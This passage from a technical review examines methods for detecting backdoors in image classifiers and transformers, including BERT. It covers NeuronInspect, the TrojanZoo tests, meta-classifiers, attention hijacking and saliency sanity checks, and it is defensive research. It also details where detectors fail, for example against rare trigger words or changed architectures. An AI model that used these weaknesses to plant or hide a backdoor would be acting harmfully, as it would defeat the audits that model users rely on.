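| Sparseness (L1 norm) only | 1.73 | none |
| Smoothness only | 1.36 | none |
| Persistence only | 2.9 | 20, 26, 12 |
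| Persistence measured by mean squared error | 2.48 | 20, 26 |
| Persistence measured by structural similarity | 1.79 | none |

The combined index of 4.03 is also the highest of the 20 patch models, so NeuronInspect apparently worked best on this model. Even there, the program no longer detected the target when it compared the heatmaps by structural similarity instead of XOR.

Huang and colleagues use different weights for digits and road signs, and they don't describe a separate set of models for choosing them. If they adjusted the weights until the known target stood out and then reported the index on the same models, new models would probably give lower values. An auditor can't adjust the weights this way, because she doesn't know which class is the target or whether there is one.

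### Tests by other groups

One independent test supports the original result. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) ran both detectors on road-sign classifiers, using Huang and colleagues' weights for NeuronInspect. Both detectors gave an index above 2 for BadNets and for the Trojaning attack, whose trigger is designed to excite chosen neurons. Both missed Tang, Du and colleagues' own attack, which was built to leave almost no gradient on clean images, as one would expect when the trigger's path is inactive.

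The larger comparison produced very different results. Pang and colleagues included NeuronInspect in TrojanZoo and tested it on eight attacks, mainly with CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 network. The standard trigger was an opaque 3×3-pixel patch. They trained ten models for each attack and reported the average index of the target class.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS | NeuronInspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
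| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.02 | 1.28 |
| Trojaning attack | 2.69 | 2.49 | 4.16 | 0.59 |
| Trigger that imitates a reflection | 2.48 | 2.32 | 4.10 | 0.78 |
| Trigger in random positions | 2.44 | 2.15 | 15.55 | 1.11 |
| Backdoor made to survive retraining | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Extra module added to the network | 0.04 | 0.89 | – | 0.71 |
| Triggered images made to look clean inside the network | 2.67 | 2.44 | 8.45 | 0.41 |
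| Trigger and model optimised together | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.15 | 0.52 |

NeuronInspect's average never reached 2. Neural Cleanse passed 2 on six of the eight attacks, and ABS did so on all seven it applied to. NeuronInspect was again much faster, taking 46 seconds per model against 1,800 for Neural Cleanse, but speed is of little use if the method doesn't detect backdoors.

Lowering the threshold would not have helped NeuronInspect. If the scores are normally distributed, a class picked at random lies 0.80 standard deviations from the median on average. NeuronInspect's average for the target classes over the eight attacks is 0.78, so they were about as far from the median as a random class. On this evidence, their heatmaps contained no usable trace of the backdoor. If TrojanZoo leaves out the constant that converts the MAD to a standard deviation, a random class would average 1.18, and the target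 classes would stand out even less.

Pang and colleagues report no index for clean models, although they describe how they would compute one. Their results therefore cannot show how often any of these detectors raises a false alarm. The high values for ABS in particular are hard to interpret without its values for clean models.

TABOR also looked better in its developers' own tests than in TrojanZoo. Guo and colleagues found it much better than Neural Cleanse, but in TrojanZoo it had the higher index on only three of the eight attacks. People who design a detector know how to tune it, and they may tune the one they compare it to less carefully. This could explain part of NeuronInspect's lead over Neural Cleanse, but hardly the fall in NeuronInspect's index from above 3 to the middle of the classes.

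### Why the results differ

BadNets-style poisoning appears in all three sets of tests, so it offers the most direct comparison.

| | Huang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Digits, road signs | Road signs | Mainly CIFAR-10 |
| Network | A convolutional network for each | 6 convolutional and 2 dense layers | ResNet18 |
| Training images poisoned | 1% | 20% | 1% |
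| NeuronInspect weights | 0.1, 1, 1 (digits); 1, 1, 10 (signs) | 1, 1, 10 | 0.00001, 0.00001, 1 |
| NeuronInspect index | 3.04 to 6.67 | above 2 | 1.28 |

Several possible explanations for the different results can be set aside. The TrojanZoo models did contain backdoors that a scanner could find, since Neural Cleanse gave the BadNets models an average score of 3.08. The share of poisoned images was the same as in the original tests. The number of classes is an unlikely cause because CIFAR-10 and the digits both have ten. The choice of attack cannot fully explain the difference either, because Tang and colleagues detected both BadNets and the Trojaning attack.

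Trigger size may have contributed. In both of Huang and colleagues' image sets, the smallest triggers gave the lowest indices. The smallest trigger on road signs was 6×6, and TrojanZoo's 3×3 patch covers a quarter of that area. But a 3×3 trigger on digits gave an index of 6.22, so a small trigger doesn't prevent detection by itself.

The images and the network are more plausible causes. A digit or a road sign fills the middle of the picture and looks much the same each time, while the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 vary in pose and background. Heatmaps for CIFAR-10 may vary so much between images that a small persistent patch is hard to detect. ResNet18 is also deeper than the network Tang and colleagues used, so the trigger's path can be switched off in more places on a clean image. Pang and colleagues also ran the detectors on two other architectures and with 6×6 triggers. Those runs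 could help to separate the causes, but if Pang and colleagues used the same default settings for NeuronInspect, the runs cannot show what better settings would have achieved.

The settings seem the most likely cause. With TrojanZoo's weights, persistence makes up almost the whole score, so the result depends almost entirely on how the program measures it. TrojanVision's documentation gives a default threshold of 0, presumably the brightness above which a pixel counts as bright. Every pixel with a positive gradient would then count, however small the gradient, so a steep gradient caused by the trigger would count the same as faint noise.

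The default sample is a tenth of the data, which for CIFAR-10 means at least a thousand images. If the program combines all their maps with the chain of XORs that Huang and colleagues published, nearly every pixel in the result is about equally likely to be 0 or 1. A 32×32 map would then score about 512 for any class, give or take 16. A nine-pixel patch that is bright in every map would contribute 0 or 9 instead of the usual 4.5, and that difference of 4.5 would be too small to notice against the random variation of 16. The target class would therefore have an index like that of a random class, which is what Pang and colleagues found on average.

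This explanation doesn't fit how little the target's index varies from model to model for most of the attacks. If the scores were random, the index should have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Pang and colleagues report between 0.05 and 0.34 for seven of the attacks, and 0.87 for the backdoor made to survive retraining. The low values for those seven suggest that the target's place among the classes depends on something the ten models share, such as the clean images or the usual look of that class's heatmap. The settings may still be the cause, but probably not only through the chain of XORs.

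The TrojanZoo result matters to an auditor even if bad settings caused it. Pang and colleagues had 80 models with known backdoors and still arrived at settings that failed. An auditor with a new classifier and no known backdoors would have less information for choosing settings.

### An experiment to decide between the explanations

Running each version of NeuronInspect on the other group's kind of model would separate most of these causes. Four kinds of model would be enough: plain convolutional networks and ResNet18s, each trained on either road signs or CIFAR-10. TrojanZoo already supports ResNet18 on road signs. All four should be tested with the same 3×3 patch as the trigger, then with a 6×6 patch to measure the effect of size.

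| If the cause is | Huang and colleagues' version should fail on | TrojanZoo's version should fail on |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation or settings | none of the four | all four |
| Network | both ResNet18 groups | both ResNet18 groups |
| Images | both CIFAR-10 groups | both CIFAR-10 groups |

The results would probably show that both the settings and the harder task matter. That would be the case if, for example, TrojanZoo's version failed everywhere and the original failed only on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. Swapping one setting at a time would then show whether the weights, the brightness threshold or the comparison between images caused the extra failures.

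The experimenters should choose the weights using one group of models and report results on another group with different target classes. They should also try dividing each feature by its spread across the classes, which needs no tuning. They should include clean models of each kind as well. If they tested 25 clean models and none was flagged as backdoored, they could be fairly confident that the false-alarm rate was below about 11%. Two clean models are too few to support a bound that low.

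The experiment would need 200 models for the 3×3 series, with 25 clean and 25 backdoored models of each kind. Running both versions at about 50 seconds per model would take under six hours on one graphics card, so most of the computing time would go to training the models. No later study appears to have run such a comparison.

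## Detectors trained on explanations from many models

NeuronInspect depends on settings, such as the weights of its three features, that an auditor with a single model has no good way to choose. If she also has models she knows to be clean or backdoored, she can set these values by training. She computes explanations for each of these reference models, reduces them to a fixed list of numbers, and trains a second classifier, often called a meta-classifier, to predict from the numbers whether a model is backdoored. She then computes the same numbers for the suspect model and uses the meta-classifier to score it.

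A meta-classifier compares models with each other rather than classes within one model, so it can work even on two-class classifiers, where the anomaly index cannot. It can also detect differences that nobody thought to look for. The auditor can measure its false alarm rate on clean reference models held out from training. But she usually needs hundreds of reference models, and her measurements apply only to suspect models that resemble them.

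Studies of these detectors usually report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models flagged. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Exciting the neurons behind a class

TrinityAI, a detector from the research institute SRI International, attributes class scores to neurons in the network's second-to-last layer instead of to pixels. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, expect a trigger to act through a few of these neurons, which they call ghost neurons. They argue that a useful trigger must survive small changes, and that training for this shrinks the weak connections until only a few strong ones remain. The detector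 works in four steps:

1. For every class, compute how much each neuron contributes to the class's score on clean images, and average over the images. On most images the model predicts some other class, so Sikka and colleagues call these attributions counterfactual.
2. Rank the neurons by their average contribution to the class.
3. Set the top-ranked neurons to twice the largest activation in the layer, adding more neurons step by step, and record how the model's accuracy on clean images falls.
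4. Give the resulting curves, one per class, to a meta-classifier. It encodes each curve and keeps the largest value of every encoded feature over all classes, so the number and order of the classes do not matter.

Suppose the largest activation in the layer is 3, so exciting a neuron raises its activation to 6. On a clean stop sign, the target's logit is 5 below the logit for "stop". Exciting a ghost neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2 adds 2 × 5.5 = 11 to the target's logit, which changes the model's answer. Exciting an ordinary neuron with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.4 adds only 0.4 × 5 = 2, so it takes three such neurons to change the answer. The backdoored model's accuracy therefore falls after fewer neurons are excited.

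The third step forces the neuron on, which partly solves the problem of a path that is off on clean images. But the ranking still depends on those images, so a ghost neuron whose activation is 0 on all of them contributes 0 and ranks behind every neuron that helps the class even slightly. Sikka and colleagues say that ghost neurons also respond to ordinary features, and they show a backdoored model in which the neurons that contribute most on triggered images also contribute strongly on clean ones. In TrojanZoo's BadNets models, the most active neurons with and without the trigger overlapped only partly, so this probably holds for only some ghost neurons. An auditor could avoid the problem by using the weights alone. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI test from the University of California, San Diego, that adds up each class's last-layer weights and looks for an unusually large sum.

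Sikka and colleagues tested the detector on four sets of models, half of them backdoored. They trained the meta-classifier on 80% of each set, tested it on 10%, and averaged the AUC over five random splits. The table compares the detector with Neural Cleanse and with Cassandra, which measures how easily small perturbations fool a model.

| | Digit classifiers | TrojAI round 1 | TrojAI round 2 | TrojAI round 3 |
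|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 810 | 1,000 | 1,104 | 1,008 |
| TrinityAI | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Cassandra | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The models in round 1 had five classes, three architectures and coloured polygons as triggers. Round 2 had up to 25 classes and 23 architectures, and some of its triggers were photo filters that change the whole image. The models in round 3 were also trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing in round 1, as one would expect from an outlier test with only five classes.

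A breakdown of the round 2 results, using a slightly different version of TrinityAI, shows where it fails.

| Backdoored models in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon triggers | 0.83 |
| Filter triggers | 0.65 |
| Trigger works on one source class | 0.55 |
| Trigger works on two source classes | 0.63 |
| Trigger works on all classes | 0.95 |
| At least 29% of training data poisoned | 0.78 |
| Less than 29% poisoned | 0.62 |

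With one source class, the detector was barely better than guessing. This may be because the averaging in the first step dilutes the contribution of a neuron that responds mainly to images of that class. The poisoning rates are also a concern, because even the dividing line of 29% is far above the 1% that Huang and colleagues used for NeuronInspect.

Sikka and colleagues computed the contributions both with integrated gradients and with the gradient times the activation. In round 3, integrated gradients gave an AUC of 0.72 and the simpler method 0.66. They suggest that adversarial training makes the simpler method less effective, but this is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. The last layer usually computes the logit of class c as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations h_i:

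z_c = Σ_i w_ci h_i + b_c

The derivative with respect to h_i is w_ci everywhere, so both methods give neuron i the same contribution, w_ci · h_i, if integrated gradients starts from a baseline of zero. The difference could come from using a different baseline or from explaining probabilities instead of logits. It could also be chance, since the standard deviations over the five splits were about 0.03 and 0.04.

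### Histograms of saliency values

TrojanInterpret returns to heatmaps over pixels. When Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanInterpret*, pasted triggers onto ordinary images, the heatmaps of clean and backdoored models differed too little to be useful. They therefore made images that widen the difference:

1. Choose one backdoored reference model and a sample of clean images. Use the model's gradients to make two altered versions of each image, one that maximises the model's output and one that minimises it.
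2. Paste random triggers, both patches and faint overlays of noise, onto the original and altered images.
3. Compute gradient heatmaps for every reference model on these images.
4. Count how often each range of heatmap values occurs, first for all values and then for only the highest, such as the top 3% and the top 1%.
5. Train a meta-classifier on these histograms.

A histogram discards the position of each value, so the meta-classifier can use how steep the gradients are but not where the steep ones lie. Pilipenko and colleagues also skipped the usual rescaling of each heatmap to values between 0 and 1, and report that this improved the results. That makes sense, since rescaling would have removed the information about steepness.

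The models came from the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, a competition with 1,000 models each for training, validation and testing. The organisers split the models evenly over four image datasets, including CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Half of the models had backdoors, triggered by patches in half of those models and by blended noise in the rest. The organisers modified both attacks to make them harder to detect.

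| | Blended: accuracy | Blended: AUC | Patch: accuracy | Patch: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GTSRB | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Published average | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of 0.98 is inconsistent with the AUC of 0.80. The competition had two clean models for every model with a blended trigger. If all the errors are missed backdoors, a 2% error rate means the detector misses 6% of the backdoored models. The other 94% then score higher than every clean model, so the AUC must be at least 0.94. If some of the errors are clean models flagged as backdoored, the minimum AUC is higher. With this accuracy, an AUC of 0.80 would be possible only if at most one model in ten was backdoored, or at most one in ten was clean.

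The two figures may come from different versions of the detector. Pilipenko and colleagues replaced their first type of meta-classifier with one that software selected automatically, which raised accuracy by 7%. The earlier version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have been about 0.91, so if they computed the AUC with that version, the AUC could be as low as 0.73. This is a guess, and the AUC is the safer figure to rely on until someone repeats the test.

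The accuracy for patches, 0.62, is below the 0.67 that a detector would get by labeling every model clean, since there are two clean models for every model with a patch. (The four values in the table average 0.64, not 0.62.)

Pilipenko and colleagues blame the small area of a patch, which contributes little to statistics over the whole image. But the top 1% of a 32 by 32 heatmap is about ten pixels, so a nine-pixel patch with steep gradients should still stand out there. The problem may instead be the random triggers. A model trained on one pattern of noise may respond to other noise as well, whereas a random patch is unlikely to activate a backdoor that needs a different patch in a different place.

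*TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) is a related detector that needs no clean images. For each logit, it starts from random noise and uses gradient descent to find one image that maximises the logit and one that minimises it, giving 20 images for a model with ten classes. It reduces these images to statistics for each pixel position, such as the minimum and the median, and trains an image network as a meta-classifier on the result. The AUC was 0.99 for CIFAR-10 models and 1.00 for TinyImageNet models. For ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes, it was 0.84 with the statistics and 0.94 when the meta-classifier received the images themselves.

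The images that minimised a logit were more useful than those that maximised one. On the CIFAR-10 models, they gave an AUC of 0.96 on their own, compared with 0.60 for the maximising images. Hussein and colleagues had expected that adding the trigger would be an easy way to lower the logits of other classes. Like the class maps of Akhtar and Jalwana, these images can reveal a trigger that does not show up in a heatmap of a clean image.

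### Attention drawn to the trigger

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, offer another kind of explanation. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or small squares of an image. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes how much every token draws on every other token:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K each hold one list of d numbers per token. Row i of A contains the weights that token i gives to all the tokens, and these weights add up to 1.

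Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*, studied vision transformers and BERT, an early language model. They found that a trigger often pulls the attention of a whole head towards itself. They say a trigger hijacks a head if more than a share α (0.3 or 0.4) of the tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token on more than a set number of test inputs.

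With the trigger present, 75% to 99% of the backdoored models in each of five sets had at least one hijacked head. In four of the sets, 3% to 18% of the clean models showed the same pattern, but 64% of the clean vision transformers trained on MNIST digits did.

Lyu and colleagues also switched off the hijacked heads to test whether the backdoor depended on them. In the image models, the attack success rate fell by 55 and 68 percentage points, while clean accuracy fell by only 4 and 5. In the text models, the attack success rate fell by about 27 points and clean accuracy by about 20, so those heads evidently also contributed a lot to classifying clean inputs.

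An auditor doesn't have the trigger, so the detector tries candidate triggers: 5,486 neutral words and some phrases for text, and random patterns of 3 by 3 pixels for images. It adds each candidate to clean inputs from one class and keeps it if at least 80% of the images, or 90% of the texts, change to the same wrong class. The model's average confidence in the right class must also fall below 10% for images or 5% for text. The detector then counts the hijacked heads, measures the attention on the candidate, and passes these and other features to a linear meta-classifier.

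This detector was 95% to 98% accurate on text models and 97% to 99% accurate on image models. Lyu and colleagues trained 2,500 models for the experiments, but the reference models added little. A simpler version dropped the meta-classifier and flagged a model if any surviving candidate hijacked an attention head, and it was at most two percentage points worse.

The attention pattern may not be essential either. Since 64% of clean MNIST transformers show it, a test for the pattern alone could be at most 68% accurate on an even mix of clean and backdoored models. The version without a meta-classifier reached 97% on these models, so the search for working candidates must have correctly identified most of the clean ones before the detector checked attention.

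For text, this search was probably easier than it would be in practice. The attackers chose their triggers from a set of neutral words, apparently the same list from which the detector drew its candidates, so the detector may often have tried the actual trigger. A real attacker could choose a rare name or a misspelling that is not on the list.

### From checking inputs to checking models

The attribution pipeline that Boston University developed for TrojAI extends *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method for checking individual inputs. For each incoming image, *MISA* computes attributions for the model's answer. A one-class support vector machine trained on attributions from clean images then checks whether they look unusual. If they do, *MISA* cuts out the features whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean and pastes them onto 100 clean images.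 It raises an alarm if the model gives at least half of those images the same label as the original image.

The last part resembles SentiNet, but MISA can also work with features inside the network. This makes a large difference for triggers that cover the whole image.

| | Using pixels | Using intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels, caught | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Patch of 8 by 8 pixels, caught | 74.3% | 94.0% |
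| Photo filter, caught | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth overlay, caught | 0% | 98.8% |
| False alarms on clean models | 2.8% | 14.7% |

MISA's overall AUC was 0.96 on about 400 backdoored models. At the pixel level, it misses photo filters even in images that contain them, so a pixel heatmap of a clean image is unlikely to reveal one. This may help explain why TrinityAI, which uses a single internal layer, had some success with filters. Not every layer works, though. On 23 road-sign models, MISA detected 99% of the triggered images using layer 12 and almost none using layer 20.

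To test whole models, the Boston University team computed attributions for clean and backdoored reference models, trained a binary classifier on them, and checked it on models it had not seen. Reese and colleagues give the attribution formula as

att(x, y) = x · ∇_x L(y, f(x))

where f is the model and L is the loss. The team also used integrated gradients of the loss. With the usual loss, −log p_y, these attributions avoid the ambiguity of single logits, but like probability heatmaps they fade when the model is confident that y is the right class.

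The pipeline reached an AUC of up to 0.99 in a TrojAI round on classifiers that detect malware in PDF files. Reese and colleagues give no score for any other round when they describe the pipeline, and "up to" suggests that 0.99 was the best of several settings. Malware classifiers are also a favourable case if they all take the same list of measurements from each file, because the tenth attribution, for example, then refers to the same measurement in every model, whereas a trigger in an image can be anywhere.

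Reese and colleagues note that their results depend heavily on the baseline for integrated gradients, for which they used options such as a vector of zeros or the average input. They also say the approach may fail for object detection, where a model finds and labels several objects in one image, and for segmentation, where it labels every pixel. In these tasks, triggers usually cause no clear anomaly in the attributions.

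An experiment by SRI supports the second limit. SRI trained a meta-classifier on histograms of gradients computed on inputs with possible triggers. The AUC was 0.91 for the PDF classifiers and 0.90 for image classifiers, but only 0.51 for object detectors. A meta-classifier that used counts of which objects the model confused with which reached 0.76 on object detectors. The more recent *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) also uses predictions instead of attributions. It counts how often each class appears among the model's raw predictions on clean images and compares the result with the training data.

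Some recent methods use attributions without a collection of reference models, and others use them to examine individual inputs. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) takes a single neural network that detects attacks on computer networks and groups its "benign" classifications by the features that contributed to them. The groups pointed to the feature the researchers had poisoned. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests whether individual inputs activate a backdoor in a language model. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) combines attention and gradients to find trigger words in a text. On one BERT model that classified film reviews, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93% to 91.5%.

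### What the meta-classifier learns

A meta-classifier will use any difference between the clean and backdoored reference models that helps separate them. If the backdoored models were trained for longer or on more images, for example, it could get a high AUC by detecting the extra training rather than the backdoors. Hussein and colleagues guarded against this in their ImageNet collection by training both kinds of model for one extra epoch from the same starting weights.

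The position of the triggers can also provide a shortcut. In the CIFAR-10 models on which TRIGS reached 0.99, the trigger was always in a corner of the image, so a meta-classifier could learn to check only the corners and miss a trigger in the middle. In the ImageNet collection the triggers were in random positions, so the AUC of 0.94 there is better evidence that the method detects backdoors in general.

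Testing a detector on a random part of the same collection cannot reveal these problems, because the test models have the same quirks as the models it was trained on. Sikka et al. and Lyu et al. both tested their detectors this way. A better test uses models that differ in some way from those used in training.

Detection seems to suffer little when the test models have different triggers from the training models. The trigger patterns differed in this way in both public collections that Hussein and colleagues used, and the AUC was still 0.99 or higher. Reese and colleagues report a similar result for a meta-classifier that uses a model's weights directly. On small classifiers of clothing images, it reached an AUC of up to 0.99 when the training models had one kind of trigger, such as a checkerboard, and the test models had another.

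TRIGS is more sensitive to a change of architecture than to a reduction in training data. It performed very well when the reference and suspect models shared an architecture, even when the reference models had seen only 6% of the training data. When the reference models were small ResNets and the suspect models were VGG networks, its AUC fell to between 0.8 and 0.9.

A meta-classifier may fail even when its reference models come from the same collection as the models it tests, if that collection is varied. The weight-based meta-classifier had an AUC of 0.96 in TrojAI's tenth round and 0.52 in the thirteenth. Both rounds concerned object detection, and in each it trained on models from that round. The tenth round had two architectures and a single set of images, which Reese and colleagues say favoured meta-classifiers. The thirteenth had more architectures and several sets of images, with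 only 121 models to learn from. A form of trigger inversion scored 0.95 and 0.93 in those rounds. It searches each model for a working trigger, so it depends less on how well the reference models match.

TrojAI's evaluators also tested how well the teams' detectors transferred between three rounds on image classification, by running each round's detectors on the models of the other two. The detectors used various methods, many unrelated to explanations, but most teams tuned or trained theirs on reference models. One team's detector did well in its own round, the third, but poorly on the models of the second and fourth. SRI's team did well in the fourth round, but its detector didn't transfer well to the earlier ones. A team from Purdue and Rutgers did better with each round, and by the fourth its detectors also worked well on the second round's models and reasonably well on the third's.

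The evaluators found overfitting within a round too. In round 4, several early entries by the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models but poorly on models the team had not seen. A later entry did worse on the training models but better on the unseen ones. Teams scored no better on the public leaderboard's test models than on a further set the evaluators held back, so the teams had apparently not adapted their detectors to the leaderboard.

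The best evidence that a meta-classifier can learn something general from explanations comes from game-playing agents. SRI's team computed how each part of an agent's observations affects its preferences among actions and its estimate of future reward. In one example, a clean agent's attributions included negative values that kept it from walking into lava, while a backdoored agent's had none. A meta-classifier trained on attributions from ordinary game states had an AUC of 0.99, and it reached 0.98 without any adjustment in a later round with randomised game worlds. However, both rounds used versions of the same lava game. The change between them is smaller than going from road signs to faces, and smaller still than going from images to text, where Reese and colleagues found that detection techniques often fail.

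The TrojAI results suggest that meta-classifiers scale to unseen models only if those models come from much the same source as the reference models. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) is more optimistic, describing meta-classifiers as scaling to unseen models but with more false positives.

The buyer in the BadNets scenario specified the architecture herself, so she could train matching reference models and plant backdoors in half of them. TRIGS worked nearly as well with 250 models as with 1,000 if each was trained on at least 8% of the training data, but noticeably worse with 100. If training compute is proportional to the amount of data, training 250 models on 8% each takes as much compute as training the full model 20 times. For TinyImageNet, 8% is about 8,000 labelled images. A buyer who outsourced the training because she couldn't afford to train one model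 is unlikely to have either the computing power or the images.

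## Whether the heatmap reflects the trained model

A backdoor lies in the network's weights and raises the logit of one class. A heatmap can therefore reveal it only if the map changes when the weights change and when the auditor chooses a different class. Some widely used heatmaps change little in either case.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps of the same image before and after replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. If the heatmap stays the same, it does not depend on what the randomised layers had learned. They started with the last layer and worked back towards the pixels, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

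In another experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

Gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM changed substantially both when layers were randomized and when the model was trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation, which clips negative signals at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, gave nearly the same maps however many layers were randomized. With shuffled labels, its maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures.

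Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that part of this result came from a bug in the code, which kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own tests, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was random. That layer computes the separate class scores, so the bug does not explain the failure that matters most for backdoor detection.

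Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmaps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods give black pixels a value of zero, so the shape of a digit on a black background remains visible even if the gradients are random. An auditor who takes absolute values of these heatmaps discards the signs, which depend most on the model.

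### Objections to the test

Researchers still use the randomisation test as a routine check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but its results are hard to interpret.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the outcome depends on the task. When an image contains only a digit, a random network and a trained one may both highlight the digit, and the trained network's map may still be correct. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided maps of a ResNet18 trained on this task highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both photographs.

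Guided backpropagation therefore does respond to training. But Yona and Greenfeld show example pictures rather than measurements, and they compare different networks. NeuronInspect relies on the map changing with the chosen class within one network, which their experiments do not show.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a heatmap of pure noise would pass easily. Adebayo and colleagues' measures of similarity included SSIM, a structural similarity index, which compares two maps A and B patch by patch. One of its factors is

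(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.0009. Identical patches have a covariance of 0.05, which makes the factor 1. Unrelated noise has a covariance of 0, which makes it 0.009. The gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good result may owe something to noise as well as to the model.

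Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising that layer may leave even the logits largely unchanged. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image to see which affected the prediction, guided backpropagation matched the effects much better than the gradient did.

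A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a heatmap is useless. Passing is also weak evidence that a heatmap is useful, especially for backdoor detection, because a random network differs from a trained one far more than a backdoored network differs from a clean one. Shuffling the labels of a ten-class dataset gives about 90% of the images a wrong label, whereas Huang and colleagues poisoned 1%. A heatmap could change completely after the shuffling but hardly at all after the poisoning.

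### How clipping copies the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why clipping makes the maps of different classes alike. For example, a patch of two pixels with values 1 and 0 might turn on four ReLU units, which two classes weight differently.

| Unit's weights on the two pixels | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
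|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | −3 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −3 | −1 |

The ordinary gradient multiplies each unit's pixel weights by its class weight and sums the results, giving (0, 2) for class A and (−2, −2) for class B. Guided backpropagation drops the negative class weights, which leaves (4, 0) for A and (2, 0) for B. After rescaling, both guided maps are (1, 0), an exact copy of the patch.

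The copy appears because a unit is on only if its weights point roughly in the direction of the patch. The contributions of units with positive and negative class weights would largely cancel, but once the negative ones are removed, the rest add up to the patch. The copy is exact for the numbers above. Nie and colleagues prove that it is approximately correct for any class in a random convolutional network with enough filters. For 3×3-pixel filters in three colours, on the order of a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

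Zeiler and Fergus's rule, which NeuronInspect probably uses, lets units contribute to the heatmap even when they are off. The weights of units that are off point away from the input patch, so their contributions cancel the copy of the input, and a random network's heatmap is noise. Max-pooling restores the copy because it sends the signal mainly to units that were on.

In a trained network, the copy is only partial and consists mostly of edges, since the trained filters screen out plain regions. Nie and colleagues compared the maps of two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. In a trained VGG-16 network, the average distance between the two maps was much larger for the ordinary gradient than for either clipping rule. They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but the network no longer recognised it. This changed the gradient map a great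 deal but hardly affected the clipped maps.

Sixt and colleagues found a related failure in a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeated multiplication pulls different signals towards the same direction. For example, the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Multiplying both by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) raises the similarity to 0.8, and after three multiplications it is 0.997. In a deep network, the maps for "cat" and "dog" can therefore differ only in scale.

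To measure this, Sixt and colleagues compared the map of the correct class with that of a random class on 200 ImageNet images. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods whose signals converged, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They conclude that negative values are essential for distinguishing the classes.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) gives one explanation for both guided backpropagation and relevance propagation. Both rules remove negative terms from the backward signal, which brings it closer to the pattern of activity in each layer. As the signal passes from layer to layer, it aligns increasingly with the image. On this view, the finished map shows what information in the image the network uses, but its values don't measure how much each pixel matters.

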